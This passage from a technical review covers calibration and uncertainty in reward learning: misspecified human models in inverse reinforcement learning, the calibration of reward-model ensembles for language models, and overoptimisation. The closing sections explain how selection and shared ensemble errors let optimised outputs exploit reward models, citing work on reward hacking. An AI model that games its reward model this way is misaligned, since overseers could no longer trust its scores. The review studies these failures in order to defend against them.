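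The researchers ran 150 simulations for each kind of mismatch. When the learner assumed fixed behaviour but the demonstrator was improving, the posterior probability of the true reward was barely above 4% after 181 trajectories. Assuming improvement when the behaviour was fixed gave a similar result. The earliest trajectories were the most misleading, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them.

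The details of the demonstrator's learning rule mattered less. One setting, λ, controls how much the demonstrator relies on the full outcome of each attempt instead of its current estimates. For a demonstrator with λ = 0.5, assuming any λ from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a posterior probability of at least 20%.

These averages don't show how overconfident the learner was. A posterior that gives each of the 25 rewards 4% is calibrated but useless, while one that puts 99% on a single reward and is usually wrong is badly miscalibrated. Both can give the true reward an average probability of about 4%. To tell them apart, the experimenter could add up the squares of the 25 posterior probabilities in each run. If the posterior is calibrated, the average of this sum equals the average probability of the true reward. The sum is 0.04 for the even posterior, which matches that average, but about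 0.98 for the confident one.

### Wrong assumptions about the available options

A shopper may buy the expensive peanuts because the flashy packet was the only one they noticed. If the learner assumes they also considered the cheap packet, it will conclude that they like flashy packaging. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to introduce a study of five kinds of error about a person's options.

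The simulations covered 24 cases of each kind in gridworlds containing lava and a goal. The simulated person gave the best demonstration among their options. Regret is the true return of a learner that knows these options minus the true return of one that doesn't.

| Options the learner assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
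| All the person's options, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's options, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the person's options, plus others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's options, plus others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change how well the learner performed. The high average in the last row comes from a few extreme cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In these cases, the person chose the better of two bad routes, but the learner assumed shorter routes with less lava had been available, so it inferred that the person liked long routes and lava.

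Freedman and colleagues also compared the entropy, or spread, of each posterior with that of the posterior for the correct options. They report that, when the person could choose the best option, the learner was overconfident if it left out some of the person's options and underconfident if it added extra ones. This is surprising because a choice from fewer options usually reveals less, so the direction of the effect needs checking before anyone relies on it.

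Entropy also doesn't measure coverage, because a posterior can be wide and still in the wrong place. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the learner assumed other routes were possible. The posterior was wider than the correct one, yet the regret was 0.666.

### People who are trying to teach

People may choose actions to inform the learner, not just to do the task well. For example, a learner must infer whether walking on grass is allowed, and starts with equal odds. If it is allowed, someone who is just walking to the goal uses the grass half the time, while someone who is teaching always uses it, to show that it is allowed. If a person who is just walking to the goal stays on the pavement, the correct probability that grass is forbidden is 67%, but a learner that assumes the person is teaching would report 100%.

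Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, tested both assumptions on data from 60 people in gridworlds. Each of three tile colours was either safe or subtracted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants scored points only for their own moves. Others knew that a second person would learn from their demonstration and that they would share in that person's score.

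Milli and Dragan found that a learner infers rewards significantly less accurately when it assumes people are teaching but they are just doing the task than when it makes the opposite mistake. Even when people were trying to teach, the learner that assumed they were just doing the task was slightly more accurate, though the difference wasn't significant. Their results show that a model that predicts human actions more accurately doesn't necessarily infer rewards more accurately.

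The experimenters measured how often the most probable reward was the true one, so the results don't show whether the reported probabilities were right. Since they set the true rewards, they could also have grouped the posteriors by the probability of the top reward and checked how often that reward was the true one in each group.

### How serious are small errors?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic one applies to tasks with continuous actions. For any data set and any assumed model, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in KL divergence, but whose inferred reward is very wrong. The construction changes the action probabilities at exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

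The optimistic theorem bounds the average squared error of the most likely reward parameters θ̂:

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(person, model)]

The expectation on the right is over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their best value, and the theorem requires c to be positive for every state and action. If behaviour hardly depends on the reward, c is tiny and the bound is very loose.

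The bounds on the KL term for specific biases can also be loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the bound is 50, but the divergence can't exceed 4.6 if the model gives every action a probability of at least 1%.

The experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In three gridworlds and three versions of Lunar Lander, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. The researchers also collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a policy to imitate them. As the researchers moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation policy, the reward error fell.

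This is useful evidence that better models help, but the only unknown in Lunar Lander was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The study measured the error of a single estimate, so it doesn't show whether a posterior would have been calibrated.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which deviations the standard models of the demonstrator tolerate with unlimited data. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will find a reward with the correct optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about the parameter β. A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no deviation.

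The person who preferred the immediate reward violates the first condition, because they usually chose the worse action. A wrong β does not violate it, but coverage can still be poor. In the example where the learner settled on a difference of 1/3, it ranked the actions correctly, but the coverage of the difference fell towards zero.

A follow-up paper by the same researchers, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), is more pessimistic. It measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. Skalse and Abate show that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance between the learned and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same holds for errors about how actions lead to new states.

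The discount result depends on rewards that contain a hidden component. This component assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory these additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, so they don't affect behaviour. But if the discount factor changes by 0.001, a state with Φ = 1,000 contributes 1 unit each time the agent enters it. A tiny discount error can therefore cause a large reward error when the hidden component is large.

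Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the squared distance between parameters. This distance can be large between a reward and its double, which rank policies identically, and is small between a tiny reward and its negative, which rank policies in opposite orders. They also question whether the likelihood usually has the required shape.

The two sets of theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about which rewards are possible. Adding a hidden component to the reward doesn't change behaviour, so c is zero in that direction and the optimistic theorem doesn't apply. With one unknown landing position, no such component exists. Small modelling errors are therefore likely to be less serious for a reward with a few well-chosen features than for one that can assign any number to every transition. However, restricting the reward may exclude the true one.

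### Wrong priors

More data usually reduces the effect of a wrong prior, but not the effect of a wrong demonstrator model. The table below shows this for the earlier example with noisy measurements of an unknown μ. In the middle column, the true values of μ have twice the standard deviation the learner assumes. In the last column, the measurement noise has twice the standard deviation the learner assumes.

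| Measurements of μ | Coverage of 90% intervals, wrong prior | Coverage of 90% intervals, wrong noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 86% | 61% |
| 100 | 89% | 59% |

The prior's influence lasts longer in reward learning, because demonstrations give little or no information about some parts of the reward. For a state that no sensible route passes through, the posterior may stay close to the prior however many demonstrations the learner sees. If the prior is too narrow there, the posterior interval will remain too narrow.

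More data also can't help if the prior excludes the true reward. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses as its main example a person who pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table. If the robot's reward has no feature for distance from the table, the robot must explain the push with some other feature. One possible remedy is to infer β along with the reward, since a low β is a sign that no candidate reward fits. This check fails if a wrong candidate explains the behaviour reasonably well.

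Experiments that vary the prior are rare. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulated a demonstrator who learned about four options over 2,000 rounds, and an inverse learner that worked backwards from the demonstrator's choice probabilities. The inverse learner assumed the wrong variance for the demonstrator's initial belief about one option. Its errors were largest in the early rounds and generally shrank afterwards. The experiment measured error, not coverage. A literature search found no inverse reinforcement learning study that varied the learner's own prior over rewards and measured coverage.

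### Tests that can reveal each fault

Standard SBC can't detect any of these faults, but an experimenter can adapt it by simulating a different demonstrator, such as a short-sighted one, and leaving the learner unchanged. The resulting coverage shows how much that bias would harm calibration, but finding out whether real people have the bias requires human data.

| Fault | Evidence that can reveal it | When it can stay hidden |
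|---|---|---|
| Assumed β too high | Held-out choices are less consistent than predicted | The learner can shrink the reward to compensate |
| Short-sighted planning | Predictions fail when delays change | All the demonstrations involve the same delays |
| Wrong set of options | The person picks an option the learner thought impossible, or reports not noticing one | Every choice is in the assumed set and nobody asks |
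| Prior too narrow | Rewards inferred for many people vary more than the prior allows | The data come from one person |
| Missing reward feature | Predictions fail in situations where the feature matters | Another feature accounts for the behaviour |

In the example, moving the delayed reward from four steps away to one exposes the bias. The person now takes the immediate reward 27% of the time, while the learner predicts 66%.

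The most direct test is to assign people known rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues and Milli and Dragan did, and count how often the posterior's 90% regions contain those rewards. Seven people with five rewards each would provide 35 trials, which would give a standard error of about 5 percentage points on the measured coverage if the trials were independent. However, people may follow assigned rewards less consistently than their own preferences, so good coverage on assigned rewards might not carry over to those preferences.

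### Giving the demonstrations less weight

A common response to a doubtful model is to raise the likelihood to a power τ between 0 and 1, which statisticians call tempering:

P_τ(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)^τ × P(R)

With τ = 1/3, every three demonstrations count as one. In the two-action example, this exactly corrects the mistake of assuming β = 3. Raising e⁶ to the power 1/3 gives e², which restores the correct 88.1%.

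The correction is exact only because the learner is given the size of the difference. If it has to estimate the difference, tempering with τ = 1/3 makes the posterior 1.7 times as wide but leaves it centred near 1/3. After 100 choices, the true value is still five standard deviations from that centre. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a similar general result, that the tempered posterior's predictions converge to those of the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit as data accumulate, provided τ stays within fixed limits.

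Tempering is more useful in small to moderate samples, where it can make inference more robust to a wrong model (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024, *Predictive performance of power posteriors*). Choosing τ is difficult. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) recommends an external criterion, such as how well the model predicts test data. Predictive accuracy may not be enough for reward posteriors, because the learner that undervalued the delayed reward already predicts perfectly in the original task.

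*Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) measured coverage while varying a similar weight. The method replaces the likelihood with another measure of fit, and the researchers multiplied a calibrated weight by factors from 0.25 to 4. Across 500 simulated data sets of 1,000 observations each, low weights made the intervals too wide and high weights gave coverage well below 95%. The effect differed between parameters, so one weight did not suit them all.

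In that experiment, an interval counted as a success if it contained the best-fitting parameter of the wrong model. By that standard, a reward posterior's interval would succeed by containing 0.38, even though the true delayed reward is 4. A literature search found no study that tested how tempering affects coverage of the true reward. In this example, the interval after 1,000 choices would need a τ of about 0.002 to include 4, which would give those choices the combined weight of about two.

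## Calibration of reward-model ensembles for language models

A coverage test needs a true reward, and nobody knows the true reward of a language model's answer. Researchers do have labels that record which of two answers somebody preferred, so they test a reward model's predicted preference probabilities against those labels. If the model gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred in each of 500 pairs, people should prefer the first answer in about 350 of them.

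This tests an ensemble's average prediction, which is not the same as testing its spread. Suppose two ensembles of five models judge the same pair of answers:

| Ensemble | Predicted probability that the first answer is preferred | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.16 |

Ensembles A and B both predict 70% on average, so any comparison of averages with labels gives them the same score. The members of A agree that people would split 70 to 30 on this pair, while the members of B disagree about the split. Only disagreement among members expresses epistemic uncertainty. One label per pair gives too little information about the split to show which ensemble has the right spread.

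### Four ways to build the spread

*RewardUQ* compares four constructions. Each starts from a pretrained language model, which turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, z.

| Method | What varies | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 20 small networks that turn z into a reward, each with a different random start | Frozen |
| Low-rank adapters | 8 sets of small matrices added to the model's layers, each with its own output layer | Original weights frozen, but each adapter changes the embedding |
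| Dropout | 20 random masks, each of which switches off part of z | Fine-tuned once |
| Bayesian linear head | A Gaussian posterior over the weights of one output layer | Frozen |

Separate heads add little compute because the language model runs only once per answer. All 20 heads are trained on the same labels, and a penalty keeps each one close to its random starting weights so that they don't become too similar. The strength of that penalty, which is a design choice, affects how much the heads disagree. Adapters take more compute, but they let the ensemble members learn different features.

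The dropout method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on preferences. The reward of an answer is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Each dropout mask gives a slightly different reward.

For the Bayesian head, the reward is r = θ · z, with a Gaussian prior on the weights θ. A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred at its peak, and the uncertainty of an answer's reward is

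u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = Σ w (z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training pairs, λ is the precision of the prior, and w = p(1 − p) ≤ ¼, where p is the predicted preference probability. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting w, which saves computation when new labels keep arriving. Each comparison then counts for at least four times as much as it should, so in directions that the data constrain well, u is at most half the correct value.

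All four methods report the interval r ± k·u, with k = 2 for separate heads and dropout, and k = 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Neither value corresponds to a stated probability such as 95%, so a user can't check the intervals' coverage until someone assigns them a nominal level.

### Centring the rewards

Preferences leave each member's offset open, and differences in offset can look like disagreement. *RewardUQ* therefore trains the separate heads and the adapters with Eisenstein and colleagues' centring penalty, which adds

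(γ/n) Σ (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))²

to each member's training loss. Here y₁ and y₂ are the two answers to prompt x, and γ sets the strength.

The paper calls this step crucial, but for three of the ten starting models, the best settings its search found used separate heads with γ = 0. The other penalty was active in all three cases and may have limited how far the heads' offsets could drift by keeping the heads near their starting weights.

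Centring matters because *RewardUQ* builds its bounds on a preference from the two answers' separate intervals:

highest probability = logistic([r₁ + k·u₁] − [r₂ − k·u₂])

The lowest probability is found by reversing the signs of the u terms. If the penalty worked perfectly, every member would have r₂ = −r₁, and the difference between the rewards would have a standard deviation of exactly u₁ + u₂, as the formula assumes. Otherwise the bounds are too wide. For example, if both answers have u = 1 and the members' scores for them have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.63, but the formula uses 2.

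The Bayesian head has a similar problem, which the penalty doesn't address. Part of z may be the same for every answer to a prompt, and comparisons don't constrain the weights on that part. The uncertainty in those weights cancels in any preference but still adds to u. This widens the intervals, while leaving out w narrows them, so the formula alone isn't enough to tell whether they are too wide or too narrow.

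A simpler approach is to compute each member's preference probability before measuring disagreement, so that the offsets cancel exactly. Gleave and Irving (2022) measured disagreement this way in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*.

### Expected calibration error and bound error

The usual measure of average predictions is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into bins and computes

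ECE = Σ_m (n_m/n) × |f_m − p_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, p_m is their average, and f_m is the share of those pairs in which the first answer won. *RewardUQ* adds the expected bound calibration error (EBCE), which for lower bounds is

EBCE = Σ_m (n_m/n) × max(l_m − f_m, 0)

The tester now bins the pairs by their lower bounds, and l_m is the average lower bound in bin m. The upper-bound version penalises observed shares above the bound. The test set contains every pair in both orders, so the two versions give the same number.

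Suppose there are 200 pairs in two groups, described here with the model's favoured answer first:

| Pairs | Average prediction | Average bounds | Share won by the favoured answer | Prediction gap | Lower bound too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0 |

The ECE is the average gap, 0.06. Adding the reversed pairs doesn't change it, because a prediction of 0.10 against a share of 0.20 has the same gap as 0.90 against 0.80. Reversing a pair turns its lower bound into an upper bound, so each violation counts in only half of the 400 entries, and the bound error is 0.0125 instead of 0.025. A bound error of 0.01 therefore means the bounds are on the wrong side by an average of 0.02 per pair.

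ECE and EBCE can both be zero for a useless model. A model that gives every pair a probability of 50% has an ECE of zero, because each pair appears in both orders and so the first answer wins exactly half the time. A model that gives every pair bounds of 0 and 1 has an EBCE of zero, because EBCE only counts bounds as errors when they are on the wrong side of the observed share of wins.

Fairly narrow bounds can also pass without containing the true preference probabilities, so EBCE does not measure coverage. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for 1,000 pairs, with bounds of 0.6 and 0.8, but the true probability that people prefer the first answer is 0.5 for half of the pairs and 0.9 for the rest. The first answer wins about 70% of the time, so both errors are close to zero, but none of the intervals contains the true probability for its pair.

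### How the ranking score treats wide intervals

*RewardUQ* counters very wide intervals with a second measure. It calls a prediction confident if the two answers' reward intervals don't overlap. If w is now the share of pairs in which the model favours the right answer, CT is the share that are confident and right, and CF is the share that are confident and wrong, the ranking score is

CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw)

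The paper uses α = 0.2. Consider a model that is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs:

| Intervals | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely wide | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 400 | 40 | 0.37 |
| Zero width | 800 | 200 | 0.40 |

The score penalises extremely wide intervals, but in this example zero-width intervals also score higher than moderate ones, even though the moderate intervals removed 80% of the confident mistakes. At this accuracy, making another group of predictions confident raises the score whenever more than 70% of them are right. The width that gives the best score therefore does not necessarily match the model's errors.

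A high score doesn't show that disagreement is informative either. If a model gave every answer the same width u, its confident predictions would be those with a large difference in reward. Those are usually more accurate, so the model could score well with no information about which of its reward estimates are unreliable. None of the four methods compared is a constant-width baseline, which would show how much the varying widths contribute.

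### What RewardUQ found

The researchers trained reward models on three preference data sets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 training pairs), Skywork (about 77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (about 273,000). Some reward models started from general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Others started from the models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which are versions of Qwen3 with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million pairs curated by people and AI together. Adapters and dropout took too much compute to test above 4 billion parameters.

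The team chose settings on UltraFeedback. It rejected those with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01, then picked from the rest by highest ranking score. It measured the final results on a separate benchmark, RewardBench.

For the two models examined in detail, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, all four methods had an ECE below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. Across the wider set of experiments, the ECE was still typically below 0.1, but the bound error was typically below 0.04 rather than 0.01. The bound error rose sharply for separate heads on Qwen3-32B, which the researchers suggest may be due to overfitting.

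These results are reasonable but leave room for large errors. An ECE of 0.1 means that predictions differ from the observed share by ten percentage points on average. Smaller models also made many predictions near 50%, which makes a low ECE easier to achieve, and they were slightly overconfident in their more extreme predictions. Because the search discarded badly calibrated settings, these figures reflect what careful tuning can achieve. The same methods could do worse without tuning.

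No method had the best ranking score in every setting. The Bayesian head led in most but fell behind separate heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more. Methods that freeze the language model did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, and they did worse than adapters and dropout when it had not. One would expect this if the frozen embedding lacks features that matter for the reward, since a new output layer can't add them.

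The improvement came from higher accuracy and more confident correct predictions, so it doesn't show that the intervals had better coverage. The Bayesian head's posterior also leaves out uncertainty about what the model learned from the earlier 26 million pairs, just as the posterior in Bayesian REX leaves out uncertainty about its frozen features.

### Where the labels come from

Calibration against labels means little unless we know who produced them. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took its labels from GPT-4, which rated four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness.

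GPT-4 and three students judged the same 400 pairs, a quarter of which came from UltraFeedback. Judges could declare a tie, so random choices would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with each student on about 60% of pairs, while the students agreed with one another on 55% to 58%. GPT-4 was therefore a reasonable substitute for one more student. But a reward model calibrated to GPT-4's labels predicts GPT-4's choices, and its calibration doesn't measure how often those choices match people's.

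Most of the Skywork labels also came from AI. According to Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, the first version had 81,973 pairs, slightly more than the later version that *RewardUQ* used:

| Source of the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

Each ArmoRM pair consists of the highest-scoring of five answers, labeled as preferred, and the lowest-scoring, labeled as rejected. These labels lack the random variation that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A learner that copied ArmoRM perfectly should predict every label with near certainty, even if people would disagree about which answer is better.

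The benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), uses pairs in which one answer is verifiably better, for example because the other contains an error, so a good reward model should choose it every time. If 70% of people would spot the error, a model that correctly gives the better answer a 70% chance of winning their vote will look badly underconfident, because the benchmark always labels that answer as better. The calibration results from *RewardUQ* therefore measure how well predicted probabilities match the chance of picking the verified answer, not how well they predict people's votes.

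### The earlier result on summaries

Gleave and Irving tested an ensemble against human labels. They trained it on 92,858 comparisons of Reddit post summaries and also tested it on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, to see how it handled unfamiliar text. The language models had 117 million, 417 million or about 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble member started from the same pretrained model with a new random output layer, and the whole network was then fine-tuned. Each member was trained on a different random half of the comparisons, with double weight.

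The averaged predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more training data. Individual labels were hard to predict, and the models matched only 61% to 65% of them on the Reddit test set. This modest accuracy is compatible with good calibration, since a model can correctly predict that many comparisons are close.

Disagreement was much less useful. In an active-learning test, the learner repeatedly drew 16 random pairs and selected the one on which the ensemble members disagreed most for labeling, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. Two other selection rules, including one that ignored disagreement and chose the pair whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, did no better.

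That failure could have had other causes, such as all pairs being about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore built a test in which they knew the correct probabilities. They trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and drew simulated labels from them. They then trained an ensemble on part of the simulated data and compared its disagreement on each pair with its error, measured as the KL divergence from the true probabilities.

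The rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and reached 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Giving members different halves of the data made no significant difference.

Some of this weakness comes from estimating the spread from so few members. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from K members as √(2/(K − 1)). The error falls from 100% with three members to 71% with five and 22% with 42, which fits the rise in correlation as the ensemble grew.

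Gleave and Irving suspect that the main cause is shared pretraining. Fine-tuning works with few labels because the members stay close to the pretrained model, but this also keeps them close to one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes. They suggest pretraining several smaller models separately, but didn't test this. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

A low correlation also does not by itself show that an ensemble is miscalibrated. Even if the ensemble's standard deviation is exactly right for every pair, the actual error is a random draw, so some very uncertain predictions will be nearly correct by luck. If the errors are Gaussian and two thirds of the standard deviations are within a factor of 1.65 of the median, a perfect ensemble's rank correlation would be only about 0.4. If the standard deviations were the same for every pair, it would be zero.

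The simulated labels allow a more direct test because the true probability for each pair is known. The experimenter can count how often it falls inside the middle 90% of the ensemble's predictions. If that happens in only 50% of pairs, the ensemble is overconfident, whatever the correlation. Gleave and Irving do not report this count, and it was impossible in *RewardUQ* because the true probabilities were unknown. Neither study therefore establishes how wide an ensemble's disagreement should be. Both also evaluate fixed sets of answers, which is an easier test than evaluating new answers that training has optimised to score highly.

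### Confidence intervals with varied annotators

Pangpang Liu, Junwei Lu and Will Wei Sun take a more classical statistical approach in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They allow some annotators to be more reliable than others by replacing the fixed β of the Bradley-Terry model with a function β(x), where x stands for facts such as the annotator's age, education and familiarity with language models. The value of β(x) can even be negative, for an annotator who tends to choose the worse answer. The reward is a weighted sum of known features φ, and its 95% interval is

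r̂ ± 1.96 √(φᵀ S φ / n)

S is the estimated covariance of the reward weights. It accounts for β(x) also being unknown, so the intervals are wider than they would be if every annotator were known to be equally reliable.

The earlier simulation results for this method concerned the weights, and coverage of the rewards themselves was slightly lower with little data. For four prompt-answer pairs, coverage ranged from 91.7% to 94.3% with 200 comparisons and was about 92% with 400 and about 95% with 600. The intervals narrowed by about 46% between 200 and 600 comparisons. If these figures also come from 2,000 simulated data sets, the standard error of the coverage is about 0.6 percentage points, so the shortfall at 400 is real but small.

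The simulated problem was very simple, with random numbers in place of prompts and answers, three reward weights, two reliability weights, and a correct assumed model. Liu, Lu and Sun then applied the method to preferences from 1,500 people, using 2,048 features from a language model and about 34,000 training comparisons. This gave about 16 comparisons per unknown weight, while the smallest simulation had 40. The theory behind the intervals assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as the data grow, so the simulated coverage may not hold for the real data.

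To get an interval for the difference in reward between two answers, the paper adds the variances of the two rewards, on the grounds that the answers came from different language models. But both estimates use the same learned weights, so their errors aren't independent. In one example, the estimated rewards are 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.14 to 1.18. If the two errors had equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the correct interval would be less than half as wide. A coverage test on differences would have revealed this, but the reported simulations test only the weights and the single rewards.

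### Divided annotators and uncertain models

In Liu, Lu and Sun's model, annotators share the same underlying reward and disagree only because they choose with different reliability. Real annotators may also want different things. If 70% prefer a short answer and 30% a detailed one, collecting more labels will estimate that split more precisely but won't make it disappear.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) builds ensembles to represent this split. Each member votes for the answer it scores higher, and the weighted share of votes should match the share of annotators who prefer that answer. In the example, members with 70% of the weight should vote for the short answer. Their disagreement would stay the same even with unlimited data, whereas members that each predict a probability should all converge on 0.7.

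One experiment trained eight ensemble members on each of four data sets, starting from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On new prompts, two to four members were enough to match the annotators' split better than any single model that always votes for the same answer in a pair. This is a weak comparison, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can output a probability such as 0.7 instead of a fixed vote. The experiment shows that a small ensemble can express divided opinions, but not that it predicts them better than a single model that outputs probabilities.

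Testing such an ensemble requires several labels per pair. If the true share is p and n people vote, the observed share has variance p(1 − p)/n. One of the data sets has an average of four voters per pair. With four voters and p = 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.23, so even a perfect ensemble would often appear wrong by 20 percentage points on a given pair. Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise's effect on comparisons between methods, but the noise still adds a constant to every method's squared error.

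*Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that most data sets have too few votes for reliable probabilities, and it used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each of 1,000 test prompts ten times. These labels show how consistently one AI model chooses, which may be quite different from how much people disagree. The votes in Halpern and colleagues' largest data set also came from models.

Reducing several votes to one majority label also affects calibration. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first answer in each of 1,000 similar pairs. If one randomly chosen person labels each pair, about 700 labels favour the first answer, and a reward model can learn the correct probability. If a large panel votes on each pair, almost every majority label favours the first answer, so a model perfectly calibrated to those labels predicts nearly 100% instead of 70%. Hahami and colleagues recommend training on probabilities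 instead of yes-or-no labels partly for this reason.

Some reward models predict a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, for example, trains such a model on the annotators' vote shares.

The method, published in 2026, uses four data sets with several annotations per comparison. A standard deviation learned this way measures how much annotators' opinions vary, and it does not necessarily grow when the model scores an unfamiliar kind of answer.

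Training the same method on a quarter, half and all of the comparisons can help show which kind of uncertainty an ensemble's spread represents. Spread caused by a lack of data should shrink as the data grow, while spread caused by disagreement among annotators should settle at a stable level. Shrinking doesn't prove that the spread is the right width at any stage, because ensemble members that share a mistake also come to agree.

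## Whether ensemble disagreement tracks error on new outputs

The tests in the previous section used fixed pairs of answers. In practice, a search or training process produces new answers and favours those with high scores. Some of these answers score high only because the reward model overrates them, so a model that is well calibrated on a test set can be badly wrong about the answers it helps to select.

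The simplest such process is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose the true rewards of the answers have a standard deviation of 1, and each score equals the true reward plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. For a randomly chosen answer, the interval score ± 1.64 contains the true reward 90% of the time. With n = 64, the winning score is on average 3.3 above the mean, and half of that excess is error, so the same interval contains the true reward only about half the time. With n = 1,000, this falls to about 20%.

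Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normally distributed rewards and errors. If the errors average zero and the mean reward is m, an answer with score s has an expected true reward of

m + (s − m) × V_R / (V_R + V_E)

V_R and V_E are the variances of the true rewards and the errors. In the example they are equal, so only half of the excess is real. A correct posterior already includes this correction, but an ensemble's average score does not. The posterior would be centred at half the score, as in the earlier example with one noisy measurement, and its intervals would keep their coverage however the answer was chosen.

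### Errors that ensemble members share

Averaging several models reduces errors that differ between them. It does nothing about an error they all make, and neither does penalising disagreement. Suppose five reward models overrate long lists by 2 points and otherwise make only independent errors:

| Answer | Scores from the five models | Average | Standard deviation | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
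| Long list | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Direct answer | 1.0, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.76 | 2 |

The models disagree most about the answer whose average score is exactly right. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average increases the list's lead from 1.0 to 1.6, so the penalty strengthens the preference for the wrong choice.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each model's error as a shared part c plus an individual part u. For J models with independent parts,

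variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement is the variance of the scores around their average. The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula. For five models with Var(c) = 0.81 and Var(u) = 0.09, the average has a typical error of 0.91 and the models have a typical disagreement of 0.27. Swapping the two variances gives a typical error of 0.50 and a disagreement of 0.80. A single model is equally accurate in both cases, but the ensemble with more disagreement has the more accurate average.

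Adding more models to the ensemble doesn't help find the error they share. If every model overrates lists by 2 points, the scores are the same as if lists really were worth 2 points more and the models had no shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so detecting a shared error requires a measurement from outside the ensemble or further assumptions.

Disagreement can still be informative on familiar inputs. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five models that predicted how an environment would change and differed only in random seed. Disagreement had a rank correlation with error of 0.68 in situations like those in training, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. This suggests that a correlation measured on ordinary test data, such as the one Gleave and Irving found, may not hold after optimisation, although the models tested here were not reward models.

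### Experiments with a gold reward model

To measure error on new answers, an experimenter needs their true rewards. Gao and colleagues obtained them by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human:

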